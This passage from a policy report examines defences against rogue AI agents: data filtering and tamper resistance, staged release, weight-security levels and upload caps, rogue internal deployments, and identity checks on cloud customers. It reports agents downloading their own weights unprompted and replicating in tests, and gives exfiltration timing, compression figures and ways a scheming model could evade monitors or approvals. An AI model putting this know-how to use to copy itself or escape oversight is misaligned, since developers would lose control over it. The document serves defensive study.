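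The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than guessing on the harder of two tests of hazardous biology. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text across 10,000 training steps. The models were still substantially resistant, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

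This is the strongest result for any safeguard on open weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. Casper and colleagues note that such tampering may cost no more than tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need to find suitable training text would hinder an attacker.

A filtered model can also use information it didn't learn in training. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on the hazardous questions, and an agent with a search tool could look for such passages itself. The researchers found that they could prevent this with circuit breaking, a second technique that trains the model so that its internal processing of dangerous topics becomes scrambled. But no combination of defences worked when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

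Teaching models false biology through fabricated documents was less successful. It often increased their measured knowledge of the hazardous topics, perhaps because the documents familiarized them with biological language.

Filtering is even less certain to work for rogue agents than for weapons. It has worked best when developers removed an entire field of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues cite one implementation that proved ineffective on gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders rely on much the same knowledge. The other skills in Palisade's experiment are even harder to isolate. A model that could not log in to a server, move large files or install software would be of little use to programmers, who are among its main customers.

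### Training models to resist tampering

Other developers leave the knowledge in place and try to make the safeguards hard to remove. A common approach is to simulate tampering during training and reward the model for keeping its safeguards afterwards. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of these methods often claim they resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that outside testers have usually defeated them within several hundred training steps.

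Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences barely changed the results of malicious tampering, and two severely damaged the abilities of the Llama models without making them safe. The best-known method, TAR, cut the worst harmfulness score of one published model by 0.12. But before tampering, that model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended version, so few people would choose to use it.

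Defences did better against weak attacks. When fine-tuning was limited and only 2% of the examples were harmful, a tuned version of the defence Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. It failed against full-strength tampering. Such a defence might protect a business that accidentally includes harmful examples when it adapts a model, but a person launching a rogue agent can use more harmful data.

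Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models somewhat more willing to comply with harmful requests. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge that filtering had removed.

### Staging or withholding a release

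The developer has the most control before it publishes the weights. In a staged release, it first offers the model to a limited group or through its own servers, watches how people use it, and adjusts the safeguards or the release plan. If it finds a serious problem at this stage, it can still withdraw the model.

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the interval, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly evaluated the model. According to TechInformed, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot then published the weights. Eleven days is a short time to fix such a problem, and a staged release protects people only if the developer is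 willing to change its plans.

Researchers have proposed ways to make a release only partly open. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, so that users can't run the rest without them, or tie the model to approved hardware. Casper and colleagues write that splitting a model slows it down and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, while hardware locks need specialised equipment. A developer could also encrypt the whole model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than any useful agent.

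A developer can also withhold the weights if the model is too dangerous in the worst case. To find out, the developer has to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, as an attacker would, and measure what it can achieve. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported doing this before releasing it.

Even a careful test may underestimate the danger, because people can increase a model's abilities after release with better fine-tuning and better harnesses. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter model with a simple harness replicated itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target machine. A developer can't recall released weights, so its decision to release a model has to account for every harness people will write later, not just the one it tested.

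Companies may also be giving replication less weight in their own safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer includes autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. Either company could still respond to a model that could replicate, but that ability alone no longer counts against release.

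### The same safeguards against misalignment

Filtering training data so that a model never learns an ability limits a rogue agent whether a person launched it or it went rogue through misalignment. A model that never learned to break into computers will struggle to do so, whether for a criminal or for a goal of its own. Either kind of agent could make up for some of the missing knowledge by searching the web. So far, the evidence for data filtering comes from biology, not from the skills a rogue agent needs most.

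However, filtering only reduces the danger from models whose developers use it. A malicious person will look for an unfiltered open model, while the greatest danger from misalignment may come from closed models inside the companies that build them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of hosted models could also filter, and keep sensitive material in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for trusted users. This would also restrict a misaligned agent, unless it was working for a trusted user or gained access to the database another way.

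Once a model's weights are public, refusals do not reliably limit either kind of agent. Making refusals harder to remove mostly hinders people who want to launch rogue agents. Even perfect tamper resistance would leave in place any bad goal the model had acquired in its original training.

Open weights also lower the barrier that Air and colleagues describe for misaligned frontier models. If a company runs an open-weight model as an agent on its own servers and the agent goes rogue, it doesn't have to steal its weights, because they are already on the machine or available to download. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent worked out that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and downloaded the weights from there, although nobody had suggested it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often.

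An escaped agent based on a closed model could switch to an openly released one. The new model would receive the agent's instructions but not the dispositions that the original acquired in training, so it might not pursue the same goal for long. Withholding a dangerous model's weights deprives both malicious people and escaping agents of a ready-made tool. However, it does not stop that model from going rogue inside the company that built it, and it fails if anyone, or the model itself, copies the weights out.

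## Security of model weights

A closed model's weights are files, which run to terabytes for the largest models. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, reports that at least one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked irreversibly.

Stealing weights saves an attacker most of the cost of building a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

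Shah and colleagues at DeepMind list weight security under misuse, since the usual worry is that people will steal the weights. But a misaligned model that wanted to run elsewhere would have to copy the same files from the same servers.

### The main defences

The simplest defence is to give fewer people direct access to the weights. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

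Developers can reduce this trade-off by hardening the interfaces through which staff use the weights. Most work on a model doesn't require reading the whole file. A researcher can send the model a question through a simple program that returns the answer and offers no easy way to copy the weights. The program should contain as little code as possible, because every extra feature gives attackers something else to exploit.

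Multi-party approval prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two users to approve access, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

Confidential computing protects weights while the model is running. Encryption can protect stored weights, but a processor has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read them. With confidential computing, the hardware decrypts the weights only in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. The hardware can also prove to another computer that it is running approved code.

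RAND's experts overwhelmingly considered this an important next step, although it wasn't ready for production use in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of the protection, and vendors don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data by combining several individually permitted operations.

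Finally, a developer can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes a preliminary version of this limit, one of more than 100 controls the company uses to protect weights. Unusual traffic can reveal a theft in progress, and Anthropic hopes eventually to set limits so low that an attacker who controls much of its network would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone notices.

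### RAND's five security levels

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing a building by force, and estimated which attackers could use each. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system at each level should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added measures |
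|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, multi-party approval, two independent layers of security |
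| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

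Companies don't publicly state which security level they have reached, as the speaker notes in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic gives the clearest indication. Its ASL-3 standard is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, which puts its target near SL3.

In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company kept its ASL-3 measures, extended its security goals to insider threats, and recommended SL4 for the industry. However, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some measures, including a RAND security level, now depend on other companies adopting them too. Anthropic argues that it might otherwise fall behind less careful competitors.

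*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are no more secure than the cloud providers that host them, and that corporate spies at one of those providers could probably steal Anthropic's. A reply from Anthropic's side said the policy doesn't cover this scenario, but the outside critic disagreed.

### How long a cap delays a copy

A cap on outbound data limits theft regardless of the method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) proposed protecting weights this way because they are far larger than the emails or source code that defenders usually have to guard.

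Suppose the weights take up 1,000 GB and the developer caps outbound data at *D* GB a day. If an attacker can compress the weights by a factor *c* and use a share *f* of the cap, the number of days needed to copy them is:

*T* = 1,000 ÷ (*c* × *f* × *D*)

Compression can make model weights much easier to steal. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100. Companies compress models less because they need to run them efficiently, whereas a thief can repair the damage from compression with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model 16-fold, and it lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a knowledge test. The higher figures are more tentative because they rest partly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals.

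The table shows the time needed if the attacker can use the whole cap (*f* = 1).

| Daily cap | No compression | 16-fold compression | 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 15 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 6.3 days | 1 day |
| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 63 days | 10 days |

A developer can't set the cap as low as it likes, because customers' answers leave through the same connection. In the discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, supporters acknowledge that the idea depends on normal traffic being roughly the same scale as the weights, which they think is reasonably likely for a company's most capable model. RAND's experts were split between those who thought output limits were extremely useful and those who thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

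Developers could set a lower cap if they sent less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's working notes from its answers before they leave the protected computers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full text for the user.

A developer can also reduce the share of traffic that an attacker can use. An attacker who controls a server might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a check that uses a separate trusted computer to test whether the model would have produced those answers. For one model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data. With 1,000 GB of traffic a day, copying a 1,000 GB model would then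 take over 200 days instead of one. Compressing the weights sixteen-fold would shorten 200 days to 12.5.

The extra time helps only if someone is looking for the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so a theft that takes *T* days has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup> chance of finishing unnoticed. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 13% for a 200-day theft and 88% for a 12.5-day theft.

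### An outside thief, a disloyal employee and the model itself

An outside thief who breaks into the servers has to send the weights over the network, so the cap sets a minimum time for the theft. Rinberg and colleagues note that a fast theft may finish before anyone can respond, while one that takes days or weeks gives security staff a chance to stop it. If the theft takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time it finishes.

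A disloyal employee may not need the network to steal weights, because they can also leave a data centre physically, for instance on a hard drive, as *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out. A network cap doesn't prevent this, so developers also need guards, device bans and rules against working alone near the servers. An employee who manages the network might also be able to raise the cap. Otherwise, an employee who tries to send the weights out over the internet faces the same delay as an outside thief.

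A misaligned model can't carry a hard drive out of the building, so unless it recruits a person to help, it has to send its weights over the network. The cap therefore restricts it at least as much as it restricts an employee. Even if the model gains access to its weights within a minute, sending 1,000 GB under a cap of 10 GB a day takes 100 days. Running many copies of the model doesn't shorten this if they share one cap, but copies in data centres with separate caps could each send part of the file.

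The developer also has to make sure the model can't change the cap. A company might give AI agents permission to maintain its network, and an agent with that permission could raise a limit set in software. RAND therefore includes hardware limits in SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit that would hold even if other defences failed and nobody noticed the attempt.

With those precautions, a cap stops a model from exfiltrating itself for the same reason that it stops people from stealing the weights over the network. It doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, so it works whether the threat comes from people or from misalignment, even though developers usually class weight security under misuse.

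The answer check that Rinberg and colleagues developed is less general. It detects tampering with the server by a person or an AI system, but they caution that it can't detect a model revealing its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. The check would accept those answers because the model produced them, though the cap would still limit how much data they could carry.

A slow leak of the weights may also be more useful to a misaligned model than to a commercial thief. An escaping agent only needs a model capable enough to keep itself running, even if that model is a year out of date and therefore of little use to a competitor.

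### External and internal rogue deployments

A model can escape its safeguards without leaving its developer's data centre. In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Buck Shlegeris defines a "rogue deployment" as one in which the developer's safety measures are absent. The model may be running on hardware that the developer doesn't control (an external rogue deployment) or on the developer's own machines without authorisation or monitoring (an internal one).

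Shlegeris considers attacks by scheming AIs (models that secretly work against their developers), company insiders, and outsiders. These attackers may also work together.

| Attacker | External rogue deployment | Internal rogue deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming AI | Copies its weights out and runs on unmonitored servers | Runs an unmonitored copy of itself on the developer's processors |
| Insider | Steals the weights, perhaps for an outside group | Runs the model for personal gain or in a power struggle, or skips safety steps out of laziness |
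| Outside attacker | Steals the weights and runs them elsewhere | Hacks into the company, runs the model there and uses it remotely |

Shlegeris argues that an AI system that isn't much more capable than people would find it hard to cause a catastrophe, because it would have to take many actions, giving its developer many chances to catch it. Starting a rogue deployment is much easier. An agent that already has access to the weights and processors might need only about twenty lines of code, and the usual monitoring would then no longer cover what it does.

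He suspects that internal rogue deployments may be the greater problem, because fairly simple measures such as upload limits could prevent models from leaving. These limits do not stop a model that stays inside. With even ten processors for an hour, it might be able to take thousands of actions in search of a more lasting foothold. The developer has the advantage of knowing where the machines are, so it can shut down the whole data centre if necessary, though at great expense.

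METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. The report predicts that such deployments will become considerably more robust.

### Can defences against people stop scheming models?

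Shlegeris suggests that guarding against insiders and outside attackers "might mostly suffice" against scheming models of roughly human ability. If so, companies that doubt their models will scheme could still be protected, because they already have commercial reasons to guard against spies. Thiergart and colleagues also treat misaligned models as a kind of insider threat, and expect defences against them to overlap substantially with defences against states. However, their draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

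The suggestion works only if companies guard against insiders. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Even a company that meets SL3 would face three difficulties it wouldn't face with human staff.

The most serious problem is that an AI agent may need extensive access for legitimate work. A company can allow only a few dozen people to access the weights directly, but this achieves little if those people give the same access to agents that train and test models all day. Shlegeris himself thinks that, even with a simple monitoring scheme, rogue internal deployments would be very hard to rule out if agents had full access to weights and a lot of computing power.

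Agents also work faster than people. A security team that would catch an employee's suspicious behaviour within a week might be too late to stop an agent that does a week's work in an afternoon. Unlike investigations and manual reviews, limits built into hardware don't depend on anyone reacting in time.

Multi-party approval relies on the people involved being unlikely to share bad intentions. Copies of a model share their training, so if one is scheming, the others may be too. If a company lets one copy approve another's request, or if both human approvers rely on the same model for advice, the second approval adds little protection. Background checks and interviews also have no obvious equivalent for a model.

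These difficulties matter much less for copying weights out of the company, which a hardware cap still slows, than for running a model inside it without authorization. In the second case, the agent may already have the processors and permissions it needs.

Much therefore depends on whether agents can do research without direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive models in isolated "weight enclaves" that execute only approved software. AI systems would run their experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. A highly capable model could also plan an experiment inside an enclave and send the plan to less capable models to carry out.

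This arrangement would give agents fewer chances to start an unmonitored copy of a sensitive model, but it would slow some work down. Enclaves in different places couldn't connect directly over a network, and staff would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Companies under commercial pressure may be reluctant to accept these limits.

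### Agents that don't need to steal weights

Weight security can't stop an agent that works through hosted access. The GTG-1002 hackers used Claude to attack other organisations without taking its weights, and a misaligned agent could do the same from inside its developer's systems if it had internet access. The commands to break into a server are small, so a cap on outgoing data designed to protect a terabyte of weights would let them through.

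Weight security also doesn't affect agents that run on public models. RAND observes that securing individual copies has no value once a developer has released the weights. A person who wants to launch a rogue agent needs to steal weights only if the open models aren't good enough. A misaligned closed model depends more on its own weights, since another model might not pursue the same goals. Weight security may therefore block a larger share of escapes by misaligned frontier models than of launches by people.

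Research knowledge is harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that it is spread across code, documents and people's expertise, and that a brief conversation can pass on some of it. A data cap would not prevent this. The recipient would still need processors and training data to build a comparable model, but would not need to take the original weights.

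## Identity checks on customers

An agent that runs on downloaded or stolen weights still needs processors, and most people and companies rent these from cloud companies. A cloud company could therefore check a customer's identity before renting them processors.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules already require banks to establish who a customer is and who really owns a company that opens an account. Banks must also monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government.

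Know-your-customer (KYC) checks have two uses in AI. Cloud companies can verify who rents their processors, and AI developers can verify who may use abilities that they withhold from the public, such as advanced hacking. These checks are relevant to misalignment as well as misuse, because a misaligned agent trying to rent a machine has to get past the same identity check as a person.

### The steps of a check

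Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require KYC from companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. They adapted the steps from banking:

1. The customer gives its company name, registered address, directors and tax number, and the provider compares these with government registries.
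2. The customer names its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. This makes it harder to hide behind a shell company.
3. The customer describes in general terms what it wants the processors for.
4. The provider adds up how much computing the customer uses and compares the total with a threshold. Warnings at 50% and 80% show which customers are getting close.
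5. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government, for instance those on a sanctions list or with unclear sources of money.
6. The provider refuses service to customers who fail the check, or cuts them off.

A customer's stated purpose is the hardest part to verify. Cloud companies promise customers privacy, and some offer confidential computing, which prevents even the provider from seeing what a customer is doing. The provider does know how many chips the customer ordered, how they are connected and how long they run, which can help to distinguish training a large model from running one. These details would not expose someone launching a rogue agent, because that person can truthfully say they want to run a language model.

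Egan and Heim wanted to apply the full check only to customers using about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. This would have affected a handful of customers in 2023, all of which could afford to comply. They were concerned with the development of new frontier models and explicitly left aside the computing used to run existing ones. But they also suggested combining their scheme with light identity checks on all cloud customers.

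### The US proposal of January 2024

The US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing the customer rented, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The government could have restricted or banned accounts from countries or people with a record of abuse.

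The proposal began as a response to ordinary hacking. Foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. According to The Record, the rented servers also give them US internet addresses, and the law bars the National Security Agency from monitoring American networks.

The department based the proposal on two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for the identity checks, and President Biden's order of October 2023 added the reports on AI training and the duties on resellers. Alvarez, Jehl and Rohol (2025) report in *One Month In* that the second Trump administration rescinded Biden's order within its first month. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal when the AGORA database of AI laws archived it in March 2025.

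### The law at the end of 2026

The department did regulate cloud computing in November 2026, but through export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the group also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

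The rule brings in know-your-customer (KYC) checks indirectly, by requiring exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve this before shipping.

The rule took effect on 19 November, but WilmerHale doubts that the department has the authority to impose all of it. The department had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to change that, the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law.

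The European Union's AI Act regulates companies that develop, sell or use AI systems. It places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it does not require cloud companies to identify the people who rent their processors.

China's Cybersecurity Law has for years required companies to verify users' identities for services such as internet access, domain registration and messaging, and large Chinese cloud companies ask customers for identity documents. These rules can cover small customers who fall below the American threshold, though they were not written with rogue agents in mind.

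### A customer who rents one processor

A single A100 processor, which rents for $1–2 an hour, is enough to run the open model that copied itself from machine to machine in Palisade's experiment. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million. A customer renting one A100 at $2 an hour would take about 2,850 years to spend that much.

The November 2026 rule would not apply to this customer either, because even an H100, which is faster than an A100, provides less than 1% of the computing power needed to trigger it. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify a foreign customer, while an American would only have had to show that they were American. Neither would have appeared in a report on AI training.

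US cloud companies have no standard set of information that they collect before opening an account. Commenters told the Department of Commerce that the companies normally require an email address and a payment method. Someone with a stolen card might therefore rent the A100 without showing any identity document.

Lowering the threshold to one processor would cover students, start-ups and researchers as well as the occasional criminal. Egan and Heim warn that monitoring every AI model would produce too much information to be useful. A light identity check without monitoring would be more practical, but a customer using their real name would pass it, since renting one A100 is not suspicious. The check would still deter people who fear being traced and help the police after a crime.

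A rogue agent can also grow without crossing a threshold. Bank customers once split large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring, and Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try something similar. Training a frontier model takes thousands of connected chips, so splitting up the work would be much easier for an agent whose copies each need only one or two processors and can run on small accounts at different companies.

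### Vetted access to hacking abilities

AI developers use identity checks more selectively. The safeguards on their public models block many hacking tasks, which also hinders people who defend networks, so developers offer approved defenders access with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it expanded the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, 2026). Approved users in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI may limit the use of such models through other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using them and why.

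Anthropic was more cautious at first. Its Project Glasswing gave around 50 organisations access to Mythos, its strongest hacking model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the number to 150 in June. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told CNN that a company should not be the sole judge of who gets access (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Anthropic argued that a slower release would restrain the arms race with hackers.

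The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. By August, OpenAI's Daybreak programme had one tier for defensive work and another for partners who need models trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities (Engadget, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers.

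Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives results from Anthropic's tests of the tiers. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multi-stage simulated cyber operations five times under each set of safeguards. The success rate without safeguards comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

| Access | Who can get it | Trials blocked at some point | Trials completed |
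|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams, and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | A few organisations that Anthropic vets with the US government | No safeguards in this test | 67.6% |

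The model performed as well at the Red Team level as it did without safeguards. Some real-time blocks remain, such as those on deploying ransomware, but these tests did not trigger them. Much of the protection therefore comes from checking who the customer is, and anyone who stole a Red Team account would have a very capable hacking tool.

Anthropic has tried to make such theft harder. It requires Red Team customers to have company verification, a phishing-resistant login and controlled credentials, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). Most customers in the programme must also let Anthropic keep data to look for misuse.

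Vetting a customer reveals nothing about the model's goals. If a misaligned agent were working for an approved security company, it would inherit the company's permissions and be blocked less often than the same agent at an ordinary business. Vetting is therefore mainly a defence against malicious people, and it restricts a misaligned agent only if the agent has to get an account by itself.

### An agent without a legal identity

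In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider the possibility that a customer is itself an AI model, one that behaves like a computer worm and looks for more processors, perhaps to replicate itself. They suggest checking that anyone who obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity, which would keep such a model out.

An AI agent has no passport, birth certificate or company of its own, so to pass an identity check it has to invent, steal or borrow an identity, or persuade a person to help. In this respect, the check is harder for a misaligned agent to pass than for a malicious person, who may have a clean record and can use their own name.

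In RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 set of self-replication tests, five leading models could rent machines from cloud companies but struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing copies on new machines and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families. That fell to nine families when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted.

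Allowing ten attempts makes sense here because a rogue agent may need only one account to get started. But it assumes that nobody reacts to the failures, and a provider might block an applicant after a few bad documents.

Newer models are probably better at passing identity checks, though the institute's rising overall score for replication combines many tasks and doesn't measure how often a model passes one. Agents have also used false identities in UK tests. Forgery is already a problem for businesses. In a survey reported by PYMNTS, 58% of companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue had dealt with AI-generated documents or deepfake-related attacks in the previous year. Trulioo, which took part in the research, sells identity checks and so benefits if the problem looks large.

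A misaligned agent may not need a false identity if the company using it has already given it an account. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that logging in proves only control of an account, and that automated programs can use valid credentials. An agent that manages a company's servers could rent another machine in the company's name, and the provider would see a verified customer making a routine purchase. Identity checks would still help the provider reach someone at the company who could say whether the purchase was authorised.

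A person who launches a rogue agent can pass the identity check and hand over the account. The agent faces the check again when it tries to spread to another provider or replace a closed account. If its launcher has left by then, it has to pass without that person's help, as a misaligned agent would. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks therefore work against both kinds of agent when they have to open new accounts. The checks can also deter people from launching rogue agents, but this deterrence doesn't apply to agents that go rogue through misalignment.

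Developers of agent software want to make it easier for agents to sign up for services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the KYAPay protocol, which combines verified identity and payment details in one digital token so that an agent can join a new service and pay for it in a single step. A rogue agent that held a valid token could use it to open accounts without further help from a person until someone revoked the token.

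Such tokens could also make agents easier to trace. The "Know Your Agent" framework in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) is meant to establish which legal person is ultimately behind an agent, what the agent may spend and how its owner can withdraw its authority. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar call for a registry that lists an owner for every identity given to software. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special type of corporation through which agents could do business, but acknowledges that the infrastructure for verifying its credentials does not exist yet.

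### Objections

Privacy groups object to how much information KYC would collect. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to store foreign customers' names, addresses, card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets, and the time and internet address of every visit to the account. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argues that this could break European data protection law, and that the reports on AI training would disclose information that the US Stored Communications Act protects.

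Egan and Heim reply that their scheme doesn't require a provider to look at a customer's code or data, and that it affects very few customers. Checks meant to catch rogue agents would affect many more, because they would have to cover people who rent a single processor. Large stores of identity documents would also attract thieves, who could use the documents to pass other companies' checks.

Without identity checks, a company may have to block more customers than necessary. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* reports that Anthropic complied by suspending access for everyone. The company may have had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign.

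Industry's main objection is cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the US in 2022, a much broader task than checking identities. Their proposal avoids most of the cost by exempting small customers. A light check on everyone would cost less per customer than a full one, but small cloud companies would also have to run it.

Cloud companies also told the US government that sophisticated attackers would deceive them with fake identities, according to The Record. This is a good reason not to rely on KYC against state hackers. It is a weaker argument against KYC for agents, because even an imperfect check forces a rogue agent to forge or steal something, and each attempt may expose it. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications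 about their AI models when deciding what to report. That would save work, but a malicious customer could lie.

Resellers weaken identity checks because the company that owns the processors may not know who is using them. Like the 2024 proposal, the November 2026 rule covers computing power sold through intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may need to learn more about their customers' customers than existing contracts allow.

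Customers could also move to providers in countries with weaker rules. Egan and Heim want an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering, and note that the US could threaten to withhold chips from countries that don't cooperate. These measures might work for the huge data centres that train frontier models, but a rogue agent could need only one careless provider anywhere in the world.

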